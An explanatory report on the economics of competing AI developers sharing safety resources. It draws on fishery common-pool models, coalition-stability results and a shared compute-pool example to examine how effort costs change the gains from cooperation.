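# Shared safety resources among competing AI developers, and how effort costs change the gains from cooperation

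## What developers could share, and why sharing is a problem of incentives

The companies that train the most capable AI models, known in the industry as frontier models, compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they face many of the same safety problems. A method for testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is useful to every company whose model might, and so is a way of training a model not to deceive its users. In this report, a *developer* is one of these competing companies, and a *safety resource* is anything that helps make AI systems safer and that several developers could share. Whether competitors would share such resources, and on what terms, is a question economists have already studied in fisheries and in research by competing firms.

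Suppose there are three developers. Each needs compute, the processing time of specialised chips, for safety work such as running a new model many thousands of times to find inputs that make it misbehave. Each also needs evaluations, which are tests for dangerous behaviour, and research on how to make models safe. They could each buy, write and discover all of this separately. If they pooled some of it, they would have to settle who gets the chips in a week when all three have a model to check, who writes the tests, and who pays for research that the other two will read for free. They would probably overuse some of these resources and underfund others. It is less clear which, and even less clear whether cooperation becomes more or less worthwhile as the work gets more expensive.

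### Effort and the gain from cooperation

*Effort* is whatever a party puts in: a fleet's fishing days, a researcher's time, the compute that a developer spends on safety. *Effort cost* is the price of one unit of it. As an illustration, let each of three developers decide whether to fund one safety research project and publish the result. A published result is worth 3 to every developer, the one that paid for it included, and a project costs 4. The payoffs to any one developer, which are invented numbers, are then these:

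| | Neither competitor funds | One competitor funds | Both competitors fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer funds | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| The developer does not fund | 0 | 3 | 6 |

A developer ends up 1 better off by keeping its money, whatever its competitors do. Under *separate choice*, where each party does what is best for itself given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium), nobody therefore funds anything and the combined payoff is 0. The *joint optimum* is the choice that maximises the parties' combined payoff. Here all three developers fund, each ends with 5, and the total is 15. This outcome may not be best for anyone other than the three developers. The *gain from cooperation* is the combined payoff at the joint optimum minus the combined payoff under separate choice, which here is 15. Contribution below the joint optimum is *underinvestment*, and use above it is *overuse*.

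At an effort cost of 5, the gain from cooperation falls to 12, and at 8 it falls to 3. Above 9 there is no gain, because a project costs more than it is worth to all three developers together. There is also no gain below 3, because each developer would fund its project anyway. The gain is largest when the effort cost is slightly more than a project is worth to one developer. It jumps at 3 because developers can only choose whether or not to fund a project, and it would change more gradually if they could vary their effort by small amounts. The example still shows that a higher effort cost can raise or lower the gain, depending on the starting cost.

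The gain from cooperation also depends heavily on *spillover*, the share of one developer's research benefit that reaches its competitors without payment. In the illustration, spillover is complete. If each competitor benefited only half as much from a result as the developer that produced it, the gain at an effort cost of 4 would be 6.

### Rivalry and depletion

Economists call a resource *rival* if one party's use leaves less for the others at that time. The word describes the resource, not its users. A chip running one developer's job cannot run another's at the same time, but any number of people can read the same paper.

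Whether use depletes the resource is a separate question. The chip is free again when the job ends, but catching fish today leaves fewer to breed and so lowers what anyone can catch next year. A *non-depleting stock* is one that use does not reduce, though it may still lose value over time. Chips age, and a test designed for last year's models may miss what this year's models can do.

A secret test set is the most awkward example of a resource that has one of the two properties without the other. It is a collection of questions kept private so that no model can learn the answers in advance. Several developers can test their models on it at the same time, so it is non-rival. But each use exposes the questions to more people and computer logs, and a model that has trained on the questions can pass without having the property the test is supposed to measure.

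Resources also differ in how hard it is to keep users out. When it is hard, a rival resource is called a *common-pool resource* and a non-rival one is called a *public good*.

| Resource | Rival? | Does use deplete it? | Keeping users out | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stock | Yes | Yes, though it regrows | Hard | Overuse |
| Compute cluster | Yes | No; capacity returns when a job ends | Easy | Overuse at busy times |
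| Secret test set | No | Yes, through exposure of the questions | Easy | Overuse |
| Evaluation methods | No | No, though they date | Easy until publication | Underinvestment |
| Published safety research | No | No, though it dates | Hard | Underinvestment |

The simplest prediction is that developers will overuse rival resources and underinvest in non-rival ones, because each ignores the effects on the others. Suppose an extra job on a shared cluster is worth a net 3 to the developer that submits it, and the delay leaves each of two competitors worse off by 2. The developer submits the job, and the group loses 1. Fishing fleets that choose their effort separately overfish for a similar reason. With research, each developer does too little because it ignores the benefit to the others.

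The test set is a counterexample to this prediction, since it is non-rival but can still be overused. Depletion seems to matter as much as rivalry. The compute cluster fits the prediction better, but only partly. Its owner can restrict access with a login, so strictly it is a common-pool resource only if the developers agree to leave it open, and a quota or a price could control the queue. Somebody also has to build the cluster, and three developers might well underinvest in it and then crowd the one they have.

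Developers may also have more reason to fund safety research than the illustration assumes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, thinks that safety work benefits the developer that does it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors adopt published safety methods and responsible practices attract the best recruits. He reports that he asked new staff to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had swayed them, and that those companies then became much more interested in it. In the illustration, a hiring advantage worth more than 1 would lead each developer to fund its project alone, which would end the underinvestment. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also grants that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the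 bottom.

### Responsible development as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the worry that competition leads developers to skimp on safety. The paper calls development responsible when most people would tolerate the risk of harm, given its severity, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimate. Responsible development takes money and time, and the lost time may matter more than the money if being first is worth more than being second, and second more than third. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. Once they have all done so, they stand roughly where they would have stood anyway, but with riskier systems.

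This is a collective action problem because companies would all be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies that do so can still compete over everything else.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Their argument requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They concede that there may be no such advantage and that late entrants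 often do better because they can build on the leader's research. They therefore present the argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

Even in such a race a company may find it rational to cooperate. With two companies, let *a* be one company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* its payoff if both defect. Let *p* be the probability that it assigns to the other's cooperation. Then it should cooperate if

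*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality, and OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, supplies examples. High Trust is a high *p*, which companies can encourage by disclosing the resources they put into safety. Shared Upside is a high *a*. Low Exposure means that *b* is not too harmful. When the European Union required lead-free solder, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because noncompliant manufacturers could not sell their goods there. Low Advantage is a low *c*, as with USB connectors, where a maker that departs from the standard has a plug that fits few devices. Shared Downside is a low *d*, as when one failure damages public trust in a whole industry. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the American nuclear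 industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate its plants.

Trust helps less than its place at the top of the list suggests. The condition can be rearranged as *p*(*a* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(*b* − *d*) > 0. In the research illustration, funding leaves a developer worse off by 1 in every column, so no amount of trust makes funding worthwhile. Trust helps where *a* exceeds *c*, that is, where a company prefers to cooperate if the other does. Otherwise the payoffs have to change. Repeated dealings can change them, since a company that defects may expect retaliation later, so Askell and colleagues regard their one-shot analysis as, if anything, too pessimistic. But they add that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-shot game again.

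Effort cost affects both the size of the gain from cooperation and the chance of obtaining it. A company that takes precautions bears this cost whether or not others follow, so a higher effort cost lowers *a* and *b* but leaves *c* and *d* unchanged. In the research illustration, raising effort cost from 4 to 5 cuts the gain from cooperation from 15 to 12 and doubles what a developer saves by not funding, from 1 to 2. OpenAI makes the converse point that cheaper and easier precautions would weaken the temptation to ignore them. A shared test might have this effect, and joint work on research and engineering is one of the four strategies that Askell and colleagues recommend. Their "cooperation surplus", the extra expected value that cooperation would bring the companies, is similar to the gain from cooperation.

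The argument rests on a model, not on figures for what developers spend. Askell and colleagues leave open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem. They also note that the model does not account for partial cooperation, unintentional neglect of safety, or cases where others cannot tell whether a company has kept an agreement.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same pressure as a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written with guidance from over 100 independent experts. Private companies have less reason to pay for prevention when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, such as the victims of sexual images generated without their consent. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that puts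 speed first, and a company that holds back a model for further tests may lose market share. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. They do not estimate the size of the resulting shortfall in safety spending.

The harm to third parties also limits what cooperation among developers can achieve. A joint optimum counts only the developers' payoffs, so three developers could reach it and still spend too little from everyone else's point of view. Some cooperation is unwelcome. As Askell and colleagues observe, a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but mostly good for their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving such problems.

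By early December 2026 several developers had publicly asked for coordination. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and they remain in close competition. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google's latest models have helped it regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post of 30 November, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and said that its own pause in training in September had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The post asks for shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain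 in control of future’*. Amodei has called for a slower pace and wants legislation requiring risk assessments and audits. Some joint work had begun by September, when OpenAI's head of global affairs said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). On 3 December American officials met the signatories of a voluntary accord on AI, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern each company's own oversight and do not include pooling compute, tests or research.

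## A fishery with several fleets

Economists have analyzed the fishery more fully than any other rival resource that use depletes. How much of their reasoning applies to AI developers depends on which steps rely on the fish running out.

### The Gordon–Schaefer model

The standard model of such a fishery combines the biology of a fish stock with the revenues and costs of the people who catch it. Gordon, an economist, and Schaefer, who supplied the biology, arrived at it independently in the 1950s. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026), a review of the field, still treats it as the baseline for analysing open access.

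Let *X* be the stock of fish. Without fishing it grows each year by

*rX*(1 − *X*/*K*),

where *K*, the carrying capacity, is the largest stock that the waters can support and *r* is the rate at which a very small stock multiplies. This is logistic growth. A small stock adds few fish because few are there to breed, and a stock close to *K* adds few because the fish compete for food. Growth is fastest at *K*/2.

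The catch is *qEX*, where *E* is the fleets' total effort, say in fishing days, *X* is the stock, and *q* is the share of the stock that one day's fishing removes. Doubling either the effort or the stock doubles the catch.

The stock is steady when the catch equals the growth. Setting *qEX* equal to *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*) and solving for the stock gives

*X* = *K*(1 − *qE*/*r*).

We call *f* = *qE*/*r* the fishing pressure. It is 0 when nobody fishes and 1 at the effort that would wipe out the stock. The steady stock is *K*(1 − *f*).

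Fish sell at a fixed price *p*, and a unit of effort costs *c*, so the fleets' combined profit is *pqEX* − *cE*. On a full stock, one unit of effort would bring in *pqK*. Let *z* be effort cost as a share of that revenue, *c*/(*pqK*). If *z* is 1 or more, fishing never pays. Otherwise, substituting the steady stock into the profit gives

combined profit = *prK* × *f*(1 − *z* − *f*).

This profit is zero when the pressure *f* is 0 or 1 − *z*, and highest halfway between. The joint optimum is therefore a pressure of (1 − *z*)/2, which leaves a stock of *K*(1 + *z*)/2 and gives a profit of *prK*(1 − *z*)²/4.

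Suppose *n* identical fleets choose their fishing pressure separately. If the other fleets together exert a pressure *g*, one fleet's profit is *prK* × *f*ᵢ(1 − *z* − *g* − *f*ᵢ), which is highest when *f*ᵢ is half of 1 − *z* − *g*. When every fleet chooses this way, each exerts (1 − *z*)/(*n* + 1). Their total pressure is *n*/(*n* + 1) times 1 − *z*, compared with half of 1 − *z* at the joint optimum. Their combined profit is *prK* × *n*(1 − *z*)²/(*n* + 1)², which is a fraction 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the profit at the joint optimum. Two fleets earn 89% of that profit, three earn 75% and ten earn 33%.

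Each fleet overfishes because it counts the loss on its own catch but not on anyone else's.

Under *open access*, anybody may join the fishery. *The Economics of Fisheries Management Course Notes* (Molina, 2017) describes how a few boats make a profit, others notice and enter, and entry continues until no profit is left. In the formula, profit reaches zero at a pressure of 1 − *z*, which leaves a stock of *zK*. When fleets choose separately, the outcome approaches this same point as the number of fleets grows.

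### What effort cost does

As an illustration, take *p* = 1, *r* = 1, *K* = 100 and three fleets.

| Effort cost (*z*) | Stock, joint optimum | Stock, separate choice | Stock, open access | Profit, joint optimum | Profit, separate choice | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 43.75 | 25 | 14.06 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 62.5 | 50 | 6.25 | 4.69 | 1.56 |

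Raising effort cost from zero to half of the revenue on a full stock cuts the gain from cooperation to a quarter of its original size. But at every effort cost, three fleets choosing their effort separately lose 25% of what they could earn together.

This is because a fleet stops adding effort once another day at sea no longer pays, and it reaches that point sooner when days are expensive. Costly effort therefore leaves more fish in the water even without an agreement. Profit falls with the square of the distance from the top of the arch, so the gain from cooperation is exactly *prK* times the square of the excess pressure. With three fleets the excess is (1 − *z*)/4. Raising *z* from 0 to 0.5 halves the excess and so cuts the gain to a quarter. The joint profit also contains the factor (1 − *z*)², so the ratio of the gain to the joint profit does not change.

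Effort costs also change the kind of loss. When effort is free, the three fleets lose fish, catching 18.75 a year when they could have caught 25. At *z* = 0.5 they catch more than they would at the joint optimum, 23.4 against 18.75, but they spend 18.75 on effort instead of 12.5. They lose money because the extra effort costs more than the extra fish are worth. A biologist might still see no overfishing, since the stock stays above *K*/2.

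The absolute gain matters when the cost of running an agreement is fixed. If meetings, inspectors and patrols cost the three fleets 2 a year however much they fish, an agreement is worth having at *z* = 0 and *z* = 0.25 but not at *z* = 0.5. If the running costs instead shrink along with the fishery, the proportional gain matters, and effort cost makes no difference to whether an agreement is worth having.

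A higher effort cost never raises the gain from cooperation in the fishery, although it could in the earlier research example. Fleets fish too much, and a higher cost leads them to fish less, as an agreement would. When developers already put in too little effort, a higher cost can move them further from the joint optimum.

All of this assumes the cost rises for every fleet alike. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, solve the same model for fleets with different costs. If one fleet's cost rises, it fishes and earns less, while the others fish and earn more. Total effort still falls and the stock still recovers, but combined profit may rise or fall.

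### The great fish war

The comparison so far is between steady states, so it leaves out the years in which a stock runs down or recovers. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, include those years. They were thinking of the international conflicts over fishing rights at the time, though they warned that these conflicts were broader than the model. Da Costa (2025), in *Fishing is not an easy game*, sets out the details.

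Two countries fish one stock. Each year they take their catches *C*₁ and *C*₂, and whatever remains grows into next year's stock:

next year's stock = (*X* − *C*₁ − *C*₂)^*α*, with *α* between 0 and 1.

Fish are measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. Each country's satisfaction in a year depends only on the logarithm of its own catch, so an extra tonne matters most when the catch is small. It values next year's satisfaction at *β* times this year's. The countries eat their fish and do not sell it. Each foresees how the other will fish, but neither may base its catch on the other's past actions, which rules out threats.

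If the countries are equally patient and choose jointly, they leave a share *αβ* of the stock in the sea each year. If they choose separately, they leave *αβ*/(2 − *αβ*). For example, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.9, they leave 45% when choosing jointly and 29% when choosing separately, and the stock settles at 0.45 and 0.29 respectively. When the countries choose jointly, they take a smaller share of a larger stock, and their total catch is larger, at about 0.25 a year against 0.21.

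Two variants make matters worse. If one country fishes first and the other adapts, the stock in the illustration settles at only 0.20. If the remaining fish multiply by a constant factor each year, with no crowding, and that factor is between 1/*β* and 2/*β* − 1, joint management lets the stock grow without limit while separate choice drives it to extinction. For *β* = 0.9 the range is 1.11 to 1.22, so this contrast holds only for a narrow band of slow-growing fish.

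Fishing effort has no cost in Levhari and Mirman's model, so the model cannot show the effect of effort cost. Like Gordon and Schaefer's work, it predicts overfishing when countries choose separately, but this agreement is no evidence for the result about *z*. Countries in the model limit their fishing only because they are patient, so a lower *β* means more fishing whether they choose separately or together.

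Patience also matters for a single owner. Li and colleagues point out that the static model's joint optimum is the right target only for an owner who values future profit as much as present profit. The more heavily an owner discounts the future, the closer the best policy comes to open access, and if other investments grow faster than the fish, the owner may prefer to sell off the stock and invest the proceeds. Effort cost limits depletion here too, because fishing a stock below *zK* is unprofitable.

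### Whether agreements hold

Parties may fail to realize a gain from cooperation because each is still tempted to defect, and no court can compel sovereign states to cooperate. An agreement therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to stay in.

Threats of retaliation are one way to sustain cooperation. Levhari and Mirman excluded such threats, but later work includes them. A Caltech working paper, also titled *The Great Fish War* (1982), analyses how likely credible retaliation is to enforce cooperation among users who interact repeatedly. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, gives conditions under which strategies that respond to past behaviour reach an efficient outcome.

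The simplest threat is to return permanently to separate choice after a single breach. Li and colleagues give the condition for this threat to work. Let *R* be a party's profit under the agreement, *T* its profit in the period when it cheats, and *P* its profit under separate choice. The party keeps to the agreement if it values profit in the next period at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) times as much as profit in the present one. In the illustration with three fleets and free effort, *R* is 8.33, *T* is 11.11 and *P* is 6.25, so the threshold is 0.57. With ten fleets it is 0.75, which is one reason cooperation is harder in large groups.

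Raising effort cost to *z* = 0.5 divides all three profits by four and leaves the threshold at 0.57. In this calculation, a higher effort cost makes the agreement less valuable but no harder to keep, because the gains from cheating and from cooperating shrink in the same proportion. But the calculation assumes that the stock adjusts immediately. In a real fishery, a fleet that cheats can at first fish the large stock that the others have been saving, so the constant threshold is best read as a limiting case. In *Fishing as a Supergame*, Hannesson (1997) finds that when fish are highly mobile, threats can sustain cooperation only among fairly few parties at reasonable discount rates, and that the number is sensitive to costs.

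Pintassilgo and colleagues ask what happens without such threats. They study stocks that straddle national waters and the high seas. These stocks account for about a fifth of the world's wild catch. Under a 1995 United Nations agreement, regional bodies such as the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization manage them. Membership is voluntary, and states that stay out have often kept fishing.

In the model, each state first decides whether to join an agreement. Members then choose their effort to maximise their combined profit, while each outsider maximises its own. The agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

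If there are more than two states and they are identical, no agreement is stable. In the three-fleet illustration with free effort, each fleet earns 8.33 if all three cooperate. A fleet that leaves earns 11.11 while the other two act as one, so it does better by leaving. The remaining two won't stay together either, because they share 11.11 as a pair, or 5.56 each, and would each earn 6.25 without any agreement. When the pair fishes less, the outsider fishes more and gets most of the benefit of the pair's restraint.

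Effort cost changes none of this, because it scales every profit in the comparison by the same factor.

Real fleets differ, and the differences help. Pintassilgo and colleagues drew the states' costs at random 50,000 times, letting *z* take any value between 0 and 1, and discarded draws in which at least one state would not fish.

| Number of states | Gain from cooperation, as a share of joint-optimum profit | Chance that an agreement of all states is stable | Share of the gain that stable agreements obtain |
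|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 26% | 78% | 87% |
| 4 | 34% | 35% | 55% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 59% | about 0 | 3% |

As the number of states grows, they have more to gain from cooperating but cooperate less. The published version of the study, *Stability and success of regional fisheries management organizations* (Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues, 2010), adds that a new entrant gives members more reason to leave and outsiders less reason to join.

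Cost differences help because the member with the lowest costs can do all the fishing and pay the others to stay in port. For three states with an average *z* of 0.2, stable agreements obtain none of the gain when costs are identical, 44% when they range from 0.1 to 0.3, and 77% when they range from 0 to 0.4. This assumes that states can agree on and make these payments, and that each member receives at least what it could earn by leaving whenever the agreement's total earnings are enough to give every member that much.

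Mullon and Mullon (2016), in *A constraint-based framework to study rationality, competition and cooperation in fisheries*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their fleets must earn a required return on their capital. A fleet with better technology or cheaper finance can survive a total catch that would bankrupt its competitor, and if the difference is large enough, it drives the competitor out and has nothing to bargain about. If fleets seek to maximise capacity instead of profit, any difference rules out a bargain. The results differ because Pintassilgo and colleagues consider only cases in which every state would keep fishing, so the strong have a reason to pay the weak. They would have no such reason if they could drive the weak out.

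Pintassilgo and colleagues also report that agreements succeed more often when effort is costly. With three states, stable agreements obtain 39% of the gain when *z* is between 0 and 0.2, and 68% when it is between 0.4 and 0.6. They attribute this to weaker competition for the fish. That explanation is doubtful because it should also apply to identical states, for which effort cost does not affect stability.

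Their formulas suggest another explanation. Whether an agreement is stable depends only on the ratios between the states' margins, where a state's margin is 1 − *z*, the share of its revenue on a full stock that remains after paying for effort. Costs between 0 and 0.2 mean margins between 0.8 and 1, so the highest margin can be at most 25% above the lowest. Costs between 0.4 and 0.6 mean margins between 0.4 and 0.6, and the difference can reach 50%. Adding the same amount to every state's cost therefore makes their margins proportionally more unequal. Across the five cost ranges that Pintassilgo and colleagues tried for three states, success is higher wherever the ratio of the highest possible margin to the lowest is larger. Higher effort costs seem to affect stability by making margins more unequal, and a rise that cut every margin by the same proportion would leave stability unchanged.

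Earlier work found the same pattern of large gains and weak agreements. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models, one of countries deciding whether to sign and one of repeated dealings. He concluded from both that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource. He restates the first model, with numbers, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.

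The example has ten identical countries that can each reduce pollution. Every unit of reduction benefits all ten, and each country's cost rises with the square of its own reduction. The countries obtain total net benefits of 38,000 if they act separately and could obtain 200,000 if they acted together. If two sign an agreement, each signatory gets 4,000, up from 3,800, while each outsider gets 4,600. A third country is no worse off for joining. A fourth would get 5,600 as a signatory and 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The stable agreement therefore has three members and raises the total to 57,200, which achieves about 12% of the possible gain from full cooperation.

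Barrett's agreement reaches three members, while an agreement among identical fishing fleets has no more than two. This is because outsiders in Barrett's model don't change what they do when others make an effort, whereas outsiders in a fishery fish more when members fish less.

In this example the gain from cooperation is inversely proportional to the cost parameter, so doubling the cost halves the gain, but the agreement still has three members. With a different benefit function, in which each additional reduction is worth less, an agreement can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. Even then, when there are many countries, most of them sign only if full cooperation would achieve very little more than each country choosing separately. The signatories' only sanction against a country that leaves is to make smaller reductions themselves. In a large group, one departure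 barely changes how much reduction is worthwhile for the rest, so the sanction is mild and deters a country from leaving only if it would gain little by doing so. Barrett grants that a different model could allow harsher punishment.

High participation is therefore poor evidence that an agreement achieves much. Developers may all sign the same commitments because the terms are close to what each would have done anyway.

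### Better technology

Sonar, stronger engines and larger nets let a boat catch more in a day. In the model they raise *q*, which lowers *z* just as a cheaper fishing day would. If technology doubles the catch per day at the same daily cost, *z* halves. In the three-fleet illustration, lowering *z* from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the stock from 62.5 to 43.75 when the fleets choose separately. The best stock also falls, from 75 to 62.5, so the fleets should fish somewhat harder with better boats. But the gap between the two stocks grows from 12.5 to 18.75, and the gain from cooperation more than doubles.

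No fleet has a reason to refuse the new equipment. When the number of fleets is fixed and each chooses its effort separately, combined profit rises from 4.69 to 10.55, so every fleet is better off even though overfishing gets worse. Under open access, the gain is temporary because new boats enter until profit returns to zero, and the stock falls from 50 to 25. Li and colleagues note that open access can lead to the collapse of the stock as effort cost approaches zero or the price of fish becomes very high. A fixed number of fleets depletes the stock less, and three fleets leave a quarter of the carrying capacity even when effort is free.

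The cost of effort also depends on what else people could be doing. Molina gives the example of a region with high unemployment, where a fisher has no other work to give up. If wages therefore don't count as a cost, open access attracts more effort and leaves fewer fish.

Better technology may also make agreements harder to sustain. Pintassilgo and colleagues suggest that rapid progress in fishing methods over the two decades before they wrote helps explain why stable agreements on straddling stocks were so difficult to form. The ratio of margins helps explain this effect, because when fishing becomes cheap for everyone, high-cost and low-cost fleets become more alike, and there is less to gain by paying one to stay in port while the other fishes. An improvement that only one fleet obtains instead raises that fleet's profit at the expense of the rest. Mullon and Mullon differ from Pintassilgo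 and colleagues on whether this then leads to an agreement or to bankruptcy.

### Which results need a stock that use reduces

Suppose fishing did not reduce the stock, so that *X* stayed at *K* however many boats went out. A fleet's profit would be (*pqK* − *c*) times its own effort. No fleet would affect another's profit, so the fleets' separate choices would also maximize their joint profit, and the gain from cooperation would be zero at every effort cost.

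In a fishery, then, cooperation brings a gain only because fishing depletes the stock. The algebra requires only that the revenue from a unit of effort fall linearly as total effort rises, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues give a general form of the problem for any number of users, in which the average return to use declines as total use grows, with no reference to a stock. If a queue for chips lowered the return to each job linearly as total use grew, the fraction 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² and the factor (1 − *z*)² would apply unchanged.

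The results depend as much on two further assumptions as on depletion. First, the price of fish is fixed, so the fleets cannot gain by holding back supply and charging more, and the whole gain from cooperation comes from better use of the sea. Second, each unit of effort costs the same as the last. A price rise would have a different effect on a resource for which the second thousand hours of effort cost more than the first.

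Other results do depend on a stock that use reduces, including the results that open access ends with a stock of *zK* and that costly effort saves fish. Levhari and Mirman's model depends entirely on depletion, because the two countries affect each other only through the fish they leave behind, from which next year's stock grows. If the stock recovered fully every year, neither country would gain by leaving fish in the sea, and patience would no longer matter.

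*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 paper in which the economists Dutta and Sundaram showed that users choosing separately can fall short of the best combined payoff without exhausting the resource, even when use reduces the stock. So a healthy stock doesn't prove that its users are cooperating well.

The results about agreements depend only on the parties' profits, so they could apply to any shared resource that produces profits of the same shape. But they assume that members cannot stop an outsider from using the resource. This is reasonable for the high seas, but the owner of a compute cluster can close an outsider's account.

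## A compute pool that refills

Suppose three developers share a cluster of chips and agree to use it only for safety work. An hour of chip time that one of them uses today is gone, but the cluster offers just as many hours tomorrow. The developers can still crowd it, and crowding hurts them much as it hurts fishing fleets.

### Overuse without depletion

Let *A* be the benefit from a unit of chip time in a week when the cluster is otherwise empty, and let *X* be the total use by all developers. Each additional unit delays everyone's jobs, and a late test result is worth less to a developer that is waiting to release a model. If every unit of use lowers the benefit per unit by 1, the benefit per unit is *A* − *X*. Each unit also costs its user *c*, which includes the engineers' time to prepare the job. A developer that uses *x* units then receives

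*x*(*A* − *X* − *c*).

For example, when *A* = 10 and *c* = 2, if two developers use 2 units each, the third receives *x*(4 − *x*), which is highest when it also uses 2. So when the three developers choose separately, they use 6 units in total. Together they receive *X*(8 − *X*), which is highest when they use 4 units in total.

| Effort cost (*c*) | Total use, separate choice | Total use, joint optimum | Combined payoff, separate choice | Combined payoff, joint optimum | Gain from cooperation |
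|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Delay alone is enough to cause overuse. Raising the effort cost from 2 to 6 cuts the gain from cooperation to a quarter of its previous value but leaves the proportional loss at 25%. The same happens in the fishery, because in both cases the return to effort falls linearly as effort increases.

Queues may not follow this pattern. *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource* (Gros, 2022) assumes that each additional unit removes the same proportion of the remaining benefit, so that a user receives *x*(e^(−*X*) − *c*). Applied to three identical users, this formula gives a loss of 59% when the effort cost *c* is zero and 29% when it is half the benefit of the first unit. On this curve, a higher effort cost reduces both the absolute and the proportional gain from cooperation.

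Gros focuses mainly on large groups. When *N* users choose separately, the typical user's payoff shrinks as 1/*N*², compared with 1/*N* if they cooperate, and in his simulations the difference starts to matter at around 10 to 20 users. A handful of frontier developers would fall below that range, but a public cluster with hundreds of users is well above it.

### Rules for one week at a time

Crowding in one week does not affect users the next week, so the manager of a cluster only has to set the right level of use for the current week. In the illustration with *c* = 2, a quota of 1.33 units per developer would achieve this. A fee of 2.67 per unit would also work, provided the revenue goes back to the group, because it would lead each developer to choose 1.33 units. A first-come, first-served queue only distributes the delay among users, but a queue works if the manager can put the most valuable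 jobs first and turn away the least valuable.

Suppose the effort cost rises to 6 and the manager forgets to change the rules. The old quota no longer restrains anyone, because the developers now want only 3 units in total. The old fee cuts their use to 1 unit, when 2 would be best. Keeping either rule leaves the group worse off by 1 that week. The manager can correct the mistake the following week with no lasting loss, whereas too high a fishing quota also reduces later catches.

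Restraint is also worth less for a compute pool than for a fishery, because fish left in the water can breed, but nobody can save an idle chip-hour for later. A limit that leaves chips idle when nobody else is waiting for them only wastes them.

### How patient the developers must be

If no manager can enforce a quota, the developers might still keep to one under the threat that, as with the fleets described earlier, breaking it would make them all return permanently to choosing separately. Whether this works depends on their *discount factor*, which is how much a developer values a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now.

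Write *a* for *A* − *c* and let there be *n* identical users. In each period a user receives

- *R* = *a*²/(4*n*) if all of them keep to the joint optimum,
- *T* = *a*²(*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²) if it alone cheats, and
- *P* = *a*²/(*n* + 1)² under separate choice.

The fishery's condition, a discount factor of at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), then simplifies to

(*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

This is 0.53 for two users and 0.57 for three, and the three-user value is the same as for the fleets. Effort cost cancels out because every payoff contains the same factor *a*².

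A cluster has no accumulated stock for a cheater to take, so the calculation fits a cluster better than a fishery. The result still depends on the straight line, however. With Gros's curve and three users, the threshold rises from 0.48 when effort is free to 0.57 when *c* is half the benefit of the first unit. The threshold is lower when effort is free because separate choice is then more wasteful, which makes the threat of returning to it stronger.

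A threshold of 0.57 is easy to meet if a period is a week. A developer that discounts the future by 10% a year has a weekly discount factor of about 0.998. That factor could fall to 0.57 if the developer believed the arrangement would probably end soon, for instance because one developer was about to win the race. Slow detection also lowers the factor, because if a breach takes a year to discover, the relevant period is a year. Developers can see immediately from a cluster's logs who has used too many hours, but the logs are less useful for checking whether a job was really safety work.

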